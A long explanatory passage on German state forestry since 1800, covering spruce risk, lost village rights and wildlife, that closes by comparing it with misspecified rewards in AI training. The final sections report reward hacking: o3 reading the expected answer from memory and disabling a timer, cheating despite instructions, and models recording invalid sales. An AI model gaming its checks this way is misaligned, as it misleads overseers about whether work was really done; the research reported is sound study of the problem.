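Felling earlier reduces wind damage because old, tall spruce is the most exposed, but it does not prevent damage to young stands. Staupendahl and Möhring (2011), in *Integrating natural risks into silvicultural decision models*, treated risk as a yearly cost and found that early losses reduced an owner's income more than late ones. No choice of felling age avoids these early losses. Staupendahl and Möhring recommend keeping a stand longer once it has survived the risky early years.

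Dieter's result suggests that the owners whose short rotations Gayer deplored were also reducing their storm losses, whether they meant to or not.

### The price of a safer forest

An average hides the bad years. In the simulations that covered 500 years, spruce had a present value of 5,500 euros on average, with a standard deviation of 2,100. The standard deviation measures how widely results scatter around the average. To express how much an owner dislikes this, Knoke and colleagues calculated a certain sum that he would value as highly as the gamble:

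Z = E − (α/2) × S²

where E is the average return, S the standard deviation, and α a number that grows with his dislike of risk. With α at 0.0004, which they consider risk-averse, the spruce is worth 4,618 euros to him.

They also tried a more dangerous setting, in which only 53 percent of spruce stands reached age 100. The average return fell by a fifth, to 4,400 euros, and the standard deviation rose to 2,450 euros. The spruce was worth about 3,200 euros to the same cautious owner, nearly a third less than before.

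Planting some beech reduces the scatter, because the two species rarely fail together. If a₁ and a₂ are their shares of the land, s₁ and s₂ their standard deviations, and k the correlation between their returns, the whole forest has a standard deviation of

√(a₁²s₁² + a₂²s₂² + 2a₁a₂k·s₁s₂)

In one set of simulations, beech had 68 percent of the risk of spruce and 59 percent of its return, and the correlation between the two was about zero. These figures imply that a forest split evenly between them would have 60 percent of the risk of pure spruce and 80 percent of its return. With beech on a quarter of the land, the forest would have 77 percent of the risk and 90 percent of the return.

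Under normal risk, a cautious owner would do best with about 10 percent beech. Under higher risk, that owner would do best with 30 percent, and a very cautious owner would want half. Knoke and colleagues conclude that economics supports mixed forest. This is weaker evidence against the planners than it sounds, because even the cautious owner keeps between 70 and 90 percent spruce.

The simulated mixture also consists of separate single-species blocks of at least a hectare. Spruce tends to survive better when it grows closely among other species, and the simulations leave out this benefit. On the other hand, they follow single hectares, while a state that owns many thousands can average out local losses. The state would still be exposed to a gale that crosses the whole country, and to the fall in prices when every owner has damaged timber to sell.

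How much income an owner should give up for safety depends on which of the planners' goals he has. Someone who wants the highest average return can plant spruce and largely ignore how much returns vary. Hartig's goal of an even yearly flow requires low risk, so an owner who takes it seriously should accept somewhat less income to reduce that risk.

### The losses since 2018

In January 2018 the storm Friederike blew down about 11 million cubic metres of timber. Years of drought followed, and bark beetles multiplied in the fallen and weakened spruce. The felling figures in BMEL-Statistik's *Holzmarktbericht 2025*, the federal timber market report, include fir and Douglas fir as well as spruce. The prices are for spruce logs of ordinary quality from state forests.

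| | 2015 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felling, million m³ | 29.5 | 47.2 | 62.2 | 62.1 | 52.8 | 46.6 | 37.7 | 32.4 |
| Price, 2015 = 100 | 100 | 82 | 71 | 84 | 104 | 105 | 103 | 112 |

The disaster might not have been obvious from sales alone. In 2020 Germany produced more than twice as much spruce sawlog timber as in 2015, which would have brought in about 50 percent more money even at 71 percent of the 2015 price. Some of that money went on harvesting. More importantly, owners were selling trees that they had meant to fell over the following decades.

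According to the national inventories, the area under spruce fell by 17 percent, or 461,000 hectares, between 2012 and 2022. The volume of standing spruce fell by 16 percent, or 190 million cubic metres, to just over a billion. (Timber-Online's *The future of the German spruce* puts the fall in volume at 17 percent.) Storms, drought, insects and other damage accounted for 62 percent of the spruce that died or was felled. Spruce losses and fellings together exceeded growth by 63 percent, so the country was far from a sustained yield of spruce.

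The damage was very uneven. North Rhine-Westphalia lost 52 percent of its spruce volume and Saxony-Anhalt 74 percent. A reserve of about a tenth could not have kept the supply of spruce steady in either state. Yet the total volume of wood in German forests was about the same in 2022 as in 2012, because the volume of most other species had grown. Less ground was bare than people had feared, partly because young trees were already growing under many of the dead ones.

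By 2025 the emergency had eased. Foresters felled 57.3 million cubic metres across all species, including 12.7 million of salvage, and Timber-Online (2026) describes both figures as comparable to those before 2018. The smaller harvest does not necessarily mean the forests were healthier, because BMEL-Statistik attributes the drop mainly to spruce, whose stock had shrunk after years of forced felling. In Thuringia the total harvest fell by 44 percent in one year. Timber-Online expects spruce to be plentiful until 2035, but expects its stock and supply to be half their present levels from 2050.

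The ministry's survey of tree health for 2025 found that fewer trees had died than the year before, but that the forest had still not recovered from the droughts of 2018 to 2020 (Uhlmann, *Man sieht den Wald ohne Bäume nicht*, 2026). The summer of 2026 was hot again, and heat and drought helped bark beetles in Baden-Württemberg (n-tv, *Dürre begünstigt Plage*, 2026). The beetles were also developing faster in Saxony, although the state forest service considered a new plague unlikely (n-tv, *Hitze begünstigt Borkenkäfer*, 2026).

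### Can we blame a plan from 1850?

A planner in 1850 could not have known that the climate would warm. If spruce still had the best expected return after he allowed for the storm and insect losses of his own time, planting it was a reasonable choice for someone who wanted a high return. We would not usually call that choice a miscalculation because a warmer climate later increased the losses.

His trees were also mostly gone by 2018. A spruce planted in 1850 on a 100-year rotation was due for felling in 1950. The average German spruce was 73 years old in 2022, so it dated from about 1949. Many of the stands that have just died were planted to repair war damage. Lorenz, Englert and Dieter (2018) note in *The German Forest Strategy 2020* that many pure conifer stands followed the large clear-cuts for reparations after the Second World War. The Thünen-Institut adds that spruce and pine are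 among the few species that cope well on open ground, and that their seed and seedlings were quick to get.

But foresters designed the normal forest to last indefinitely, so their plans had to allow for conditions they could not foresee. Gayer argued in 1886, without predicting warming, that a forest must be able to cope with an uncertain future and that only mixed forest could.

Losses were also heavy before the recent droughts. Salvage already made up 43 percent of the Bavarian state harvest in the 1990s, and the 53 percent survival rate in the dangerous setting came from data Möhring published in 1986. Warming worsened a weakness that spruce already had, so it can't excuse all of the damage.

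Warming also affected some species more than others. Pretzsch and colleagues cite a ranking in which spruce loses the most growth in a drought and oak the least, with fir, Douglas fir, beech and pine in between. Between the inventories, the volume of spruce fell by 16 percent, while beech gained 7 percent and oak nearly 14. Beech and oak gained partly because owners left old broadleaved trees standing, and by the time the Thünen-Institut published the results, beech showed clear drought damage that the surveyors had not yet seen. A mixed forest would have suffered too, so only the extra loss under spruce counts against the choice of species.

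That extra loss counts against Hartig's promise to posterity, which covered losses from any cause, but it does not show that a planner whose goal was a high return misjudged the odds he faced.

Foresters who plant spruce today have less excuse than their predecessors, because they know the risks have grown. LfL's *Rechengrundlagen für den Beitrag in LWF aktuell* (2020), a set of calculations from Bavaria, describes spruce-led stands as promising only on the best sites and in cooler, wetter places above 600 metres.

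## Which losses were known at the time, and to whom?

How much we can blame a planner for a loss depends partly on whether anyone had pointed it out to him. Scott lists fodder, fruit and sap among the things foresters left out of their accounts. In 1813 the Saxon government had decreed that the real purpose of woodland was to produce wood, and that grazing, grass, leaves, litter, sap and berries were secondary products that had to give way wherever they interfered with wood production. Saxon officials had therefore considered these uses and ranked them below timber.

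### Buying out the villagers

For centuries farmers had used woodland as extra farmland, as Grewe (2011) explains in *Woodlands*. They grazed cattle, sheep and goats there, fed pigs on acorns and beech nuts, cut leafy branches for winter fodder, and spread fallen leaves on their fields. In many regions these uses were about as important as the wood itself. But the woods had never been open to everyone. Rights usually belonged to full members of a village or cooperative, who tried to keep newcomers out.

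The 1813 decree restricted these rights without ending them. Villagers could take what their own households needed, but could not trade in it. Cattle had to stay out of young plantations until the trees had grown beyond their reach. A landowner who fenced off common land for planting had to provide equally good pasture elsewhere.

Under a second Saxon law, passed in March 1832, either side could demand an end to a right in return for compensation. A commission of a lawyer and a practical farmer met on the spot to settle the terms. The landowner could choose to give a lump sum, a yearly sum or a piece of land, or for some rights a yearly quantity of wood. A state bank helped landowners pay at once.

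The compensation depended on who applied to end the right. A landowner who applied had to pay what the villager would lose, but if the villager applied, the landowner could choose to pay what the forest would gain instead. Suppose a farmer's right to rake litter was worth 10 thalers a year to him, and ending it would add 15 thalers' worth of wood. The landowner could pay 10 and keep 5. If the extra wood was worth only 6 thalers, the landowner would not apply, but if the farmer did, the landowner could offer 6.

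A landowner who followed this procedure had to count the villager's loss as a cost. By the early 1870s no private or communal rights remained in the Saxon state forests, and most former holders had taken cash. Prussia was slower. One of its budgets from about the same time set aside £75,000 (roughly 1.5 million marks) for buying out rights, less than a tenth of what its state forests earned after expenses.

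The compensation did not reach everyone who lost. The 1832 law covered only legal rights, so someone who gathered wood or grazed a goat with the owner's permission got nothing when the permission ended. Where a whole village held a right, its members voted on selling it, with votes weighted by rank, so richer farmers could sell pasture that poorer neighbours depended on. The money went to the current holders, although their grandchildren would have inherited the right. Defenders of the law replied that the money went into better houses and farms, which the grandchildren would inherit instead.

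### Fallen branches

In 1841 the assembly of Prussia's Rhine Province debated whether to punish the gathering of fallen branches as theft. In 1842 Karl Marx, the 24-year-old editor of a Cologne newspaper, attacked the deputies' speeches in a series of articles, *Debates on the Law on Thefts of Wood*. He later wrote that the debate was among the things that first turned his attention to economics.

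Marx argued that cutting a growing tree injures the owner's property, and that carrying off felled logs also takes the work that went into felling them. But he wrote that the owner owns only the tree, and a fallen branch no longer belongs to it. He thought the poor had a customary right to gather such leavings, just as they had a right to glean the fields after harvest.

He also complained more generally that reformers recognised customs that came with a legal title and overlooked those that did not. This complaint fits the Saxon law well. When governments took over monastery land, they gave the monasteries some compensation but gave none to the poor people who had lived on the monasteries' charity.

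One deputy warned the assembly that long prison terms would put otherwise honest people among hardened thieves, and proposed a small police penalty for taking fallen wood. Another answered that people in his district cut gashes in young trees, waited for them to die, and then collected them as fallen wood. This was a serious objection, but Marx answered it mostly with sarcasm. The assembly kept the word "theft". It also let the warden who brought a charge set the value of the stolen wood, although the forest owner paid his wages.

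The deputies then discussed bilberries and cranberries. One defended poor children, who had always picked the berries to earn a little money for their parents. Another replied that traders in his area were already shipping the berries to Holland by the barrel. Landowners had tolerated the picking while the berries were worth little, but objected once there was a market for them.

Marx quoted the deputies from their published minutes, so his articles are good evidence that the legislators knew whom they were hurting, even though he was partisan and had not seen the draft of the law. The articles don't show how many people went to prison, but wood offences were certainly common. Grewe reports that in earlier centuries many territories earned more from forest fines than from selling wood, and compilations of Prussian criminal cases for 1833 to 1850 list wood theft separately from all other crimes.

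Villagers resisted in court as well as in the woods. In the Bavarian Forest, several villages fought the state for decades and kept their rights. In the Spessart, a poor wooded region farther west, people broke the forest laws unusually often. They also hired lawyers, who used the foresters' own arguments, but the administration nearly always won.

These conflicts faded after about 1850. Grewe attributes this largely to coal, artificial fertiliser and emigration, which reduced the number of people who needed the woods. Foresters had been trying to stop grazing and litter raking for decades, but succeeded only when farmers had alternatives. In the meantime, families who could not afford coal or fodder suffered most.

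### What the trees gained

Some of these uses did harm the forest. Grewe considers it indisputable that people were gradually overusing the woods, though rulers who complained about it also wanted control of a valuable resource. Ending grazing and litter raking served both the planners' goal of more timber and Cotta's goal of undamaged soil. Meeting the stated objective therefore involved giving up grazing and litter.

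The loss of grazing was sometimes deliberate. Cattle find little to eat in a dense conifer stand, and Grewe gives this as one reason foresters favoured conifers. Overcutting is also easier to notice where all the trees are alike.

*The Horka Litter Raking Incident* (2021), a study of an illegal raking in Moravia in 1845, argues that neither foresters nor peasants were a uniform group, and that the usual story of foresters defending the soil against ignorant, harmful peasants is too simple.

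Ending the old rights also affected wildlife. Livestock had kept many woods open, which suited oaks. The edges of the clearings had more kinds of tree than the dark conifer forests that followed. Once the grazing rights ended, owners felled many of the old oaks and turned the land into fields or denser forest.

### Hollow trees and nesting boxes

Foresters knew from the beginning that insects could devastate conifers. Mölder, Schmidt and Meyer (2017) report in *Forest management, ecological continuity and bird protection in 19th century Germany* that large outbreaks in the late eighteenth century had already led several German states to protect insect-eating birds and bats. They searched every volume of a leading forestry journal from 1825 to 1900 and found 215 contributions on old trees, hollow trees, birds and bats.

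Many of the useful species live in hollow trees, and in 1819 the forester Karl Friedrich von Sponeck asked his colleagues to leave such trees standing. The zoologist Constantin Gloger campaigned for the same thing in the 1850s. In a book published posthumously in 1865, he called on every German government to forbid its foresters to fell hollow trees. An anonymous reviewer, evidently a forester, replied that nobody competent would let a tree rot for the sake of birds where wood fetched a decent price, and recommended nesting boxes instead.

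Foresters took up nesting boxes with some enthusiasm. The state forests of Hanover used them, a carpenter in Hesse advertised them in the journal from 1864 to 1880, and supporters collected 795 thalers for Gloger's work. The use of the boxes in the 1860s shows that foresters had recognised part of the problem while the conversion to conifers was still under way, and had chosen the remedy that didn't require them to give up any timber. Scott, by contrast, presents the boxes as an attempt to repair the damage after monoculture had failed.

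An old oak with a crown 11 metres across covers about 100 square metres, so leaving one hollow tree of that size per hectare would have taken up only about 1 percent of the land. It is less clear how much timber the birds would have saved. In 1892 the entomologist Adalbert Seitz was already questioning how useful forest birds were.

Some foresters disagreed with the official practice. Carl Gieseler, a head forester in Hanover, had learned in the 1830s to remove every hollow tree from old oak stands. In 1894, after watching useful birds decline for decades, he recommended keeping hollow trees. Osterheld, a chief forester in the Palatinate, admitted in 1897 that as a young man he had often deceived his supervisor to save trees with woodpecker holes.

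### Gayer's warning and the Saxon beeches

Warnings about the pure stands themselves became more common in the 1880s. Richard Hölzl, a historian of the conflicts over Bavaria's forests, reports that foresters were then warning of disease and impoverished soil. In his 1886 case for mixed forest, Gayer also told the planners that they would miss their own goals. Hesselman later made much the same complaint in Sweden.

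Almost sixty years before Gayer, Cotta had called the preference for pure stands a prejudice, but the conversion continued. Gayer had a better chance of success because coal had been reducing demand for firewood since the 1860s. The Bavarian administration therefore had less reason to fear a shortage and was looking for new purposes for its forests.

A planner in 1830 could reasonably have sided with Hartig against Cotta, because nobody had measured the difference. By 1890 he would have had to explain away the damage from the gales of the 1860s and the nun moth. But he could soon have cited the first results from the research plots, which favoured pure spruce.

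In the 1920s some foresters in Saxony began putting beech back into pure spruce forests in the Ore Mountains, on the Czech border. Axer, Kluckow and Wagner (2022) describe their method in *Evaluation of a Restoration Approach After One Century*. The foresters planted young beeches in circles 10 to 25 metres across, with five to seven circles to a hectare and 40 to 50 metres between them. They wanted the fallen leaves to restore the soil, and the beeches to seed themselves among the spruce so that the next forest would be mixed. They also hoped for smaller losses from storms and insects, a better water balance and a more attractive forest. They did not expect the beeches to become good timber.

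Six circles of beech, each 20 metres across, cover about 19 percent of a hectare. If that ground produced nothing worth selling, the spruce on the rest would have to grow 23 percent better to make up for it. If Plochmann was right that pure spruce loses 20 percent of its growth, and the beeches prevented all of that loss, the hectare would yield 81 percent of the original harvest with beech and 80 percent without, so the owner would roughly break even. If he could also sell the beech as fuel, and it grew at the rate given in the yield tables of 1900, the circles would reduce the total volume by only about 6 percent.

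A century later, Axer and colleagues examined the humus along lines running out from the centres of four circles. Beneath the beeches they mostly found humus with active soil life. The most active form they recorded was common there, but at 50 metres their model predicted it in only about 10 percent of places. The layer of half-rotted litter was also thicker farther from the beech. The benefit reached about 40 metres from the centre, so circles spaced as the foresters had planned could also improve the ground between them.

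Around two other circles, young beeches had come up as far as 69 metres away. They were about 3.4 times as dense inside fences that kept deer out as outside them.

The study covers only six places, and nobody had recorded the humus there before the planting. The steady change with distance still makes the beeches the most likely cause. Axer and colleagues did not test whether the neighbouring spruce grew better as a result.

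Even-aged pure spruce still dominates the study area. Fences are expensive, and the beeches take up space during the present rotation but mostly benefit the next one. An owner who discounts at 3 percent has little reason to plant them, even if he believes everything Gayer wrote. State foresters who rejected discounting had less excuse for not planting them.

### Beauty, health and water

Some people objected to the new forests for reasons unrelated to timber. In 1815 August Niemann, who taught forestry in Schleswig-Holstein, opposed turning broadleaved woods into conifers because it would change the "whole natural character" of a region. In 1821 Saxon planners mapped such a change for a patchy wood of oak, beech, birch and alder on 2,000 hectares of poor soil near Leipzig, drawing the conifer forest they wanted there in 80 years. After 50 years the forest was well on the way to matching the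 map, though foresters had spared many of the young oaks.

Interest in old trees was common among foresters until the 1850s. Pfeil, who had promoted the clear-cutting of pine, remarked in 1841 that no profession had sacrificed more of life's poetry than forestry. Mölder and colleagues found far fewer articles on remarkable trees from the 1850s on, partly because the journal's new editor, Gustav Heyer, was a forest economist who supported the soil-rent school, and partly because fewer remarkable trees were left to write about.

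Most foresters who defended wildlife did so because it was useful. They wanted to protect birds that ate insects but still treated ravens, eagle-owls and most birds of prey as vermin. The preamble to the national bird protection law of 1888 also recognised aesthetic and moral reasons for protecting birds. Mölder and colleagues found only two contributions to the journal that stressed such reasons.

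Others argued that forests benefited people who never used the wood. Bader and Riegert, in *Interdisciplinarity in 19th and Early 20th Century*, begin with Konrad Anton Zwierlein, a spa doctor who wrote in 1807 that forests were good for health and even for the happiness of states. In 1825 the French statistician Alexandre Moreau de Jonnès published an influential study of deforestation. Researchers later measured how forests moderated temperature, regulated water, and protected against wind and avalanches.

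This work did little to change management, because nobody would pay forest owners for such benefits. In 1887 the economist Julius Lehr attributed them to romantic feeling and denied that an effect that earned the owner nothing was a function of the forest. Max Endres, a professor of forest policy in Munich, reviewed the evidence in 1905 and took the benefits seriously, but they still brought owners no income. Professors had described these values in print decades before anyone required foresters to provide them.

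In 1960 many German foresters still believed that ordinary timber production would also supply all the other benefits of forests. Karl Hasel, a professor at Göttingen, told their annual meeting in 1968 that putting wood and income first was out of date. Many foresters resented this because they had seen how badly the country needed wood during and after the war. Other countries in northern Europe were changing course at about the same time. Hölzl and Oosthoek date the start of the move from production to multipurpose forestry to around 1970.

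West Germany put the change into law in 1975, when the Federal Forest Act gave equal standing to a forest's economic, protective and recreational functions. The act listed the ecosystem, climate, water, clean air, soil fertility, landscape and recreation among a forest's purposes, but it did not mention carbon storage by name. A forester who ignored those listed purposes after 1975 was failing at a stated objective.

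### Is it fair to judge the planners by later values?

Faulting a planner of 1850 for neglecting carbon storage would make little sense. Pure spruce is not clearly worse for storing carbon anyway. On the best land, spruce grows at least as much dry wood by weight as beech, and about half of that weight is carbon.

The raw humus that worried Cotta's successors also stores carbon. The thick mat of needles in the earlier example weighed 45 tonnes more per hectare than the thin one. That difference would hold roughly 22 tonnes of carbon, about as much as eleven years of wood growth. Beech may mix more carbon into the mineral soil, where it tends to last longer. Spruce stands are also more likely to die early. Germany's standing spruce lost about 36 million tonnes of carbon between 2012 and 2022, though some of that carbon is now in buildings, and growth in other species offset the loss.

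Spruce forests probably supply less water than beech forests. In winter, spruce needles catch rain and snow that would reach the ground in a leafless beech wood, and some of this evaporates. But a planner in the mountains in 1850 had little reason to think that a town downstream would want the lost water.

Recreation in the woods became widespread only in the late nineteenth century, when city walking clubs began marking paths and building huts. Where the walkers owned the forest, their wishes could affect its management immediately. The forester Gustav Kraft noted in 1893 that the city of Hanover kept many overmature oaks and beeches in its forest, against forestry principles, because the inhabitants wanted them. The states could have done the same in some of their woods but had less reason to, since most visitors paid nothing.

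It is fairer to criticise the planners for the loss of species that live in old trees and dead wood. Many beetles, fungi and lichens need these habitats to persist in the same place for centuries, and die out locally when there is a gap. Nobody in 1850 could have listed these species or known how much later generations would value them. But foresters had accepted a duty to posterity, and they knew their successors could not quickly replace the old trees they were removing.

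In 1840 the forest scientist Gottlob König asked a congress of German farmers and foresters in Brünn to preserve what was left of the giant trees and stands of earlier times. He thought the foresters of the future might want to compare nature's methods with their own "narrow-minded forestry arts". The states would have given up very little timber by keeping a few hectares in each district. An oak can live for 300 to 900 years, so one planted to replace an old one felled in 1840 would still be young today.

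## What are misspecified objectives and proxy goals in AI training?

To compare the German forests with an AI system, we need some idea of how such a system comes to have a goal. Designers usually train the system rather than write rules for what it should do. They start with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable settings, and let a training procedure adjust them.

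In reinforcement learning, the system makes an attempt and other software gives it a score, called the reward. Training then changes the system's settings slightly so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Suppose a language model writes ten programs for the same task and three pass the designers' tests. Training makes the model more likely to write programs like those three. If one of them passed only because it detected the test and printed the expected answer, training makes that trick more likely too.

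The reward may come from automatic tests, people's ratings, or a second network trained to predict those ratings. It strengthens some behaviours and weakens others, but only during training. A system can earn a high reward without containing any representation of the reward, and it may go on to pursue something else.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between what the designers want, the reward they write, and the goal that best describes what the trained system does. If the reward differs from what the designers want, the objective is misspecified. The reward may leave out something that matters, or it may measure the right thing badly. If the system's behaviour differs from the reward, the system may have learned a proxy goal, which is a different goal that correlated with reward during training.

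### A reward that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a hypothetical world with several attributes that people care about. More of each is better, but they compete for the same limited resources, and each has a minimum it cannot fall below. The designers give a machine a reward that includes only some of these attributes, and the machine keeps changing the world to increase that reward.

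If this process settles, every attribute the reward leaves out ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute the reward includes, and score higher, so the process would not yet have settled.

Land gives a simple example. Suppose 100 hectares can carry either timber or grazing, and people's welfare is

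√t + √g

where t is the number of hectares under timber and g the number under grazing. The square roots mean that the first few hectares of each use matter more than later ones. The reward counts only timber.

| Timber, hectares | Grazing, hectares | Reward | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 90 | 10 | 90 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 10.0 |

A machine that starts with 10 hectares of timber makes people better off until it reaches 50. After that it makes them worse off, slowly at first. Going from 50 hectares to 90 lowers welfare by 1.5 units, and adding the last 10 hectares lowers it by another 2.6. Someone who checked welfare only early on would conclude that the reward was working well.

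The theorem does not imply that the final state is bad, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that it may even be the best one available. If grazing mattered a tenth as much, so that welfare was √t + 0.1√g, the ideal plan would leave about one hectare for grazing and give a welfare of 10.05. Planting only timber would give 10, a loss of half a percent. To show that a reward does harm, we therefore need to know both what it leaves out and how much people lose when those things reach their minimum.

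In the land example, the loss is limited because grazing cannot fall below zero hectares. A second theorem covers cases where an omitted attribute can fall much further. It assumes, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Under that assumption, the machine will eventually push welfare below any given level if the omitted attribute's minimum is low enough.

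Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, but they can reward only two of these. Whichever two they choose, overall welfare ends up lower than it started.

One remedy is to forbid the machine from changing anything the reward doesn't cover. In the land example, it could then plant timber only where nobody grazed animals. This is hard in practice because the designers may not know everything they left out.

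Another remedy is to keep revising the reward. With 10 hectares of timber and 90 of grazing, an extra hectare of timber adds about three times as much welfare as an extra hectare of grazing, so it makes sense to reward timber. At 50 hectares of each, an extra hectare of either adds the same welfare, and the designers should stop the machine. This works only if the machine changes the world slowly enough for people to notice and respond.

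### A measure that stops tracking the aim

A reward can also target the right goal but measure it badly. In an example described by DeepMind (2020), designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, so they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm instead flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks.

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart similarly observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimizing a proxy measure can break its link with the goal.

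| Goodhart effect | What breaks the link | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also chooses lucky errors | The best scorers on a test include some who guessed well |
| Extremal | The relationship is different at extreme values | Wind speed rises with height in one way near the ground and in another way high up |
| Causal | Acting on the measure changes what it depends on | Many windmills on a windy site slow the wind there |
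| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the measure | People supposedly bred cobras in colonial India to collect a bounty on dead ones |

The regressional effect is unavoidable, because no measure is exact, but it is the mildest. If skill and luck contribute equally to the differences in test scores, students who score 20 points above the mean are, on average, only 10 points above it in skill. Choosing students by their scores is still better than choosing them at random. With the other effects, optimizing the measure strongly can achieve less of the goal than optimizing it moderately.

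Reinforcement learning is probably the closest parallel to the cobra bounty, although training can produce an exploit that no human or machine intended. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a harmless case from OpenAI. The company wanted to give its chatbot a "Nerdy" personality, and the network that scored this personality happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The chatbot learned to mention them. OpenAI then trained later models on some of the chatbot's answers, and those models learned to do the same.

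In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) studied when optimizing a proxy begins to worsen performance on the true objective. They built thousands of small artificial problems, such as finding a way across a grid, and gave each a true reward and a series of proxies that differed from it more and more. Then they optimized each proxy with increasing pressure. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell. This figure depends on the mix of problems and proxies they chose, so it isn't an estimate of how often this happens in commercial systems.

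Their explanation is geometric, and an invented example illustrates it. Suppose a system controls two quantities, x and y, which both start at zero. It can raise x to at most 1 and y to at most 2. The proxy rewards x + y, but the designers want to maximize x − y/2.

Training raises x and y together until both equal 1, and what the designers want rises from 0 to 0.5. At that point x has reached its limit, so training can only increase the proxy by raising y. By the time y reaches 2, what the designers want has fallen back to 0, although the proxy has risen throughout.

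If the designers had wanted x + y/2 instead, the last stage would have raised their result from 1.5 to 2. We can draw each reward as an arrow pointing in the direction in which it increases fastest. The arrow for x + y/2 is 18 degrees from the proxy's arrow, while the arrow for x − y/2 is 72 degrees from it. As long as the angle is less than 90 degrees, the first steps help. But when the system reaches a limit and has to change direction, the new direction may be harmful, and a wider angle makes this more likely.

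This gives a rule for stopping in time. If θ is the largest angle the designers consider possible, they should stop when

rate at which the proxy is rising < sin θ × its fastest possible rate

In the example, once x reaches its limit, the proxy rises at 71 percent of its fastest rate, and 0.71 is roughly the sine of 45 degrees. Designers who think the angle could be larger than 45 degrees should stop optimizing at that point.

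The rule prevented every fall in Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the type of problem. The example shows why, since designers who feared an angle of 72 degrees but wanted x + y/2 would stop at 1.5 and miss a quarter of what they could have had. They also have to estimate θ without knowing exactly what the true reward is.

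In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues cite the paper's result that no interesting proxy is guaranteed to be unhackable.

A small mistake in a reward can have large effects. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers rewards that give some credit for a useful step towards the goal. Suppose that reaching the goal earns 1,000 points, after which the system must wait 100 turns before trying again, while staying at the intermediate step earns 50 points a turn. The reward for the step is only a twentieth of the reward for the goal, but a system that never leaves the step earns five times as many points per turn.

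### A correct reward and a wrong goal

A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard demonstration, using a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns 10 points. Nothing else earns any. A computer generates the levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising them.

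During training, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. When the coin was somewhere else in the test, the agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

In training, an agent that headed for the coin would have earned exactly the same score as one that headed right. The reward therefore favoured neither behaviour, and heading right was apparently easier to learn.

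Langosco and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases where a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one, and so earns little reward. If the system got stuck or moved at random, that would be a failure of ability.

Success rates can hide the problem. In the follow-up study *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent still got the coin in 59 percent of the levels where the coin had been moved, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5 percent. An agent running to the end of a level hits many coins by accident, and the small difference may only reflect the standard agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

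More varied training helped. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agents went for it far more often in the test. But designers have to know what to vary. In another experiment, agents learned to find a yellow line in a maze, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and usually chose the gem. Their training hadn't indicated whether colour or shape mattered, and it isn't obvious which choice would be the mistake.

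A system may also treat a means as an end even if it is never rewarded for the means. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to open chests with keys. The agents earned points only for opening chests, and keys were scarce. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agents often collected every key before opening the remaining chests, even though the extra keys were useless.

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that earned a point for every tree it cut down in a small simulated wood. Trees grew back faster when more were standing, so the best long-run plan was to leave most of them alone. The agent was clumsy at first, and for a long time cutting faster always earned more. By the time it was skilful, it was cutting down the last few trees. It then earned almost nothing for a long period, until it learned to keep six to nine trees standing.

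The reward was correct throughout, and further training with it eventually corrected the agent's behavior. This was possible because the simulation occasionally added a tree, even on bare ground. In versions that didn't, the agent wiped out the trees permanently.

### Reward hacking in current models

A language model is reward hacking when it gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. By 2025 this was common in models trained to reason through reinforcement learning. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of programming and research tasks. One task was to write a fast program, and METR's software checked the program's result against a correct answer. The program o3 wrote searched the computer's memory for that answer, returned it, and switched off the part of the system that would have timed it properly.

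According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), an early version of o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on one set of tasks. On another set, cheating was more than 43 times as common, and on one task in that set the model cheated every time. METR suggests the rates may differ because the model could read the scoring program for the second set.

The model cheated despite understanding the task. METR asked it ten times whether its plan for the fast program followed the user's intentions, and it answered no every time. On another task, it planned to cheat in 80 percent of runs under the original instructions. The rate was still 80 percent when METR asked it not to cheat, 70 percent when METR asked it not to reward hack, and 95 percent when METR asked it to use only the methods the task's designer had probably intended. With 20 runs for each wording, these differences could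 easily be chance, but none of the requests came close to stopping the model from planning to cheat.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, looked for the cause. They designed eight situations that offered a way to cheat, some unrelated to programming. In one, a model acting as a sales assistant could meet its quota only by recording an invalid sale. Every model they tested cheated at least some of the time in most of the situations.

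They then compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, one model was produced by training the other further, including with reinforcement learning for reasoning. The further training raised the rate of cheating by 32 to 170 percent. On average, cheating roughly quadrupled in the programming tasks and rose by 43 percent in the others. Some of this increase may reflect greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes made too little progress on a task to cheat.

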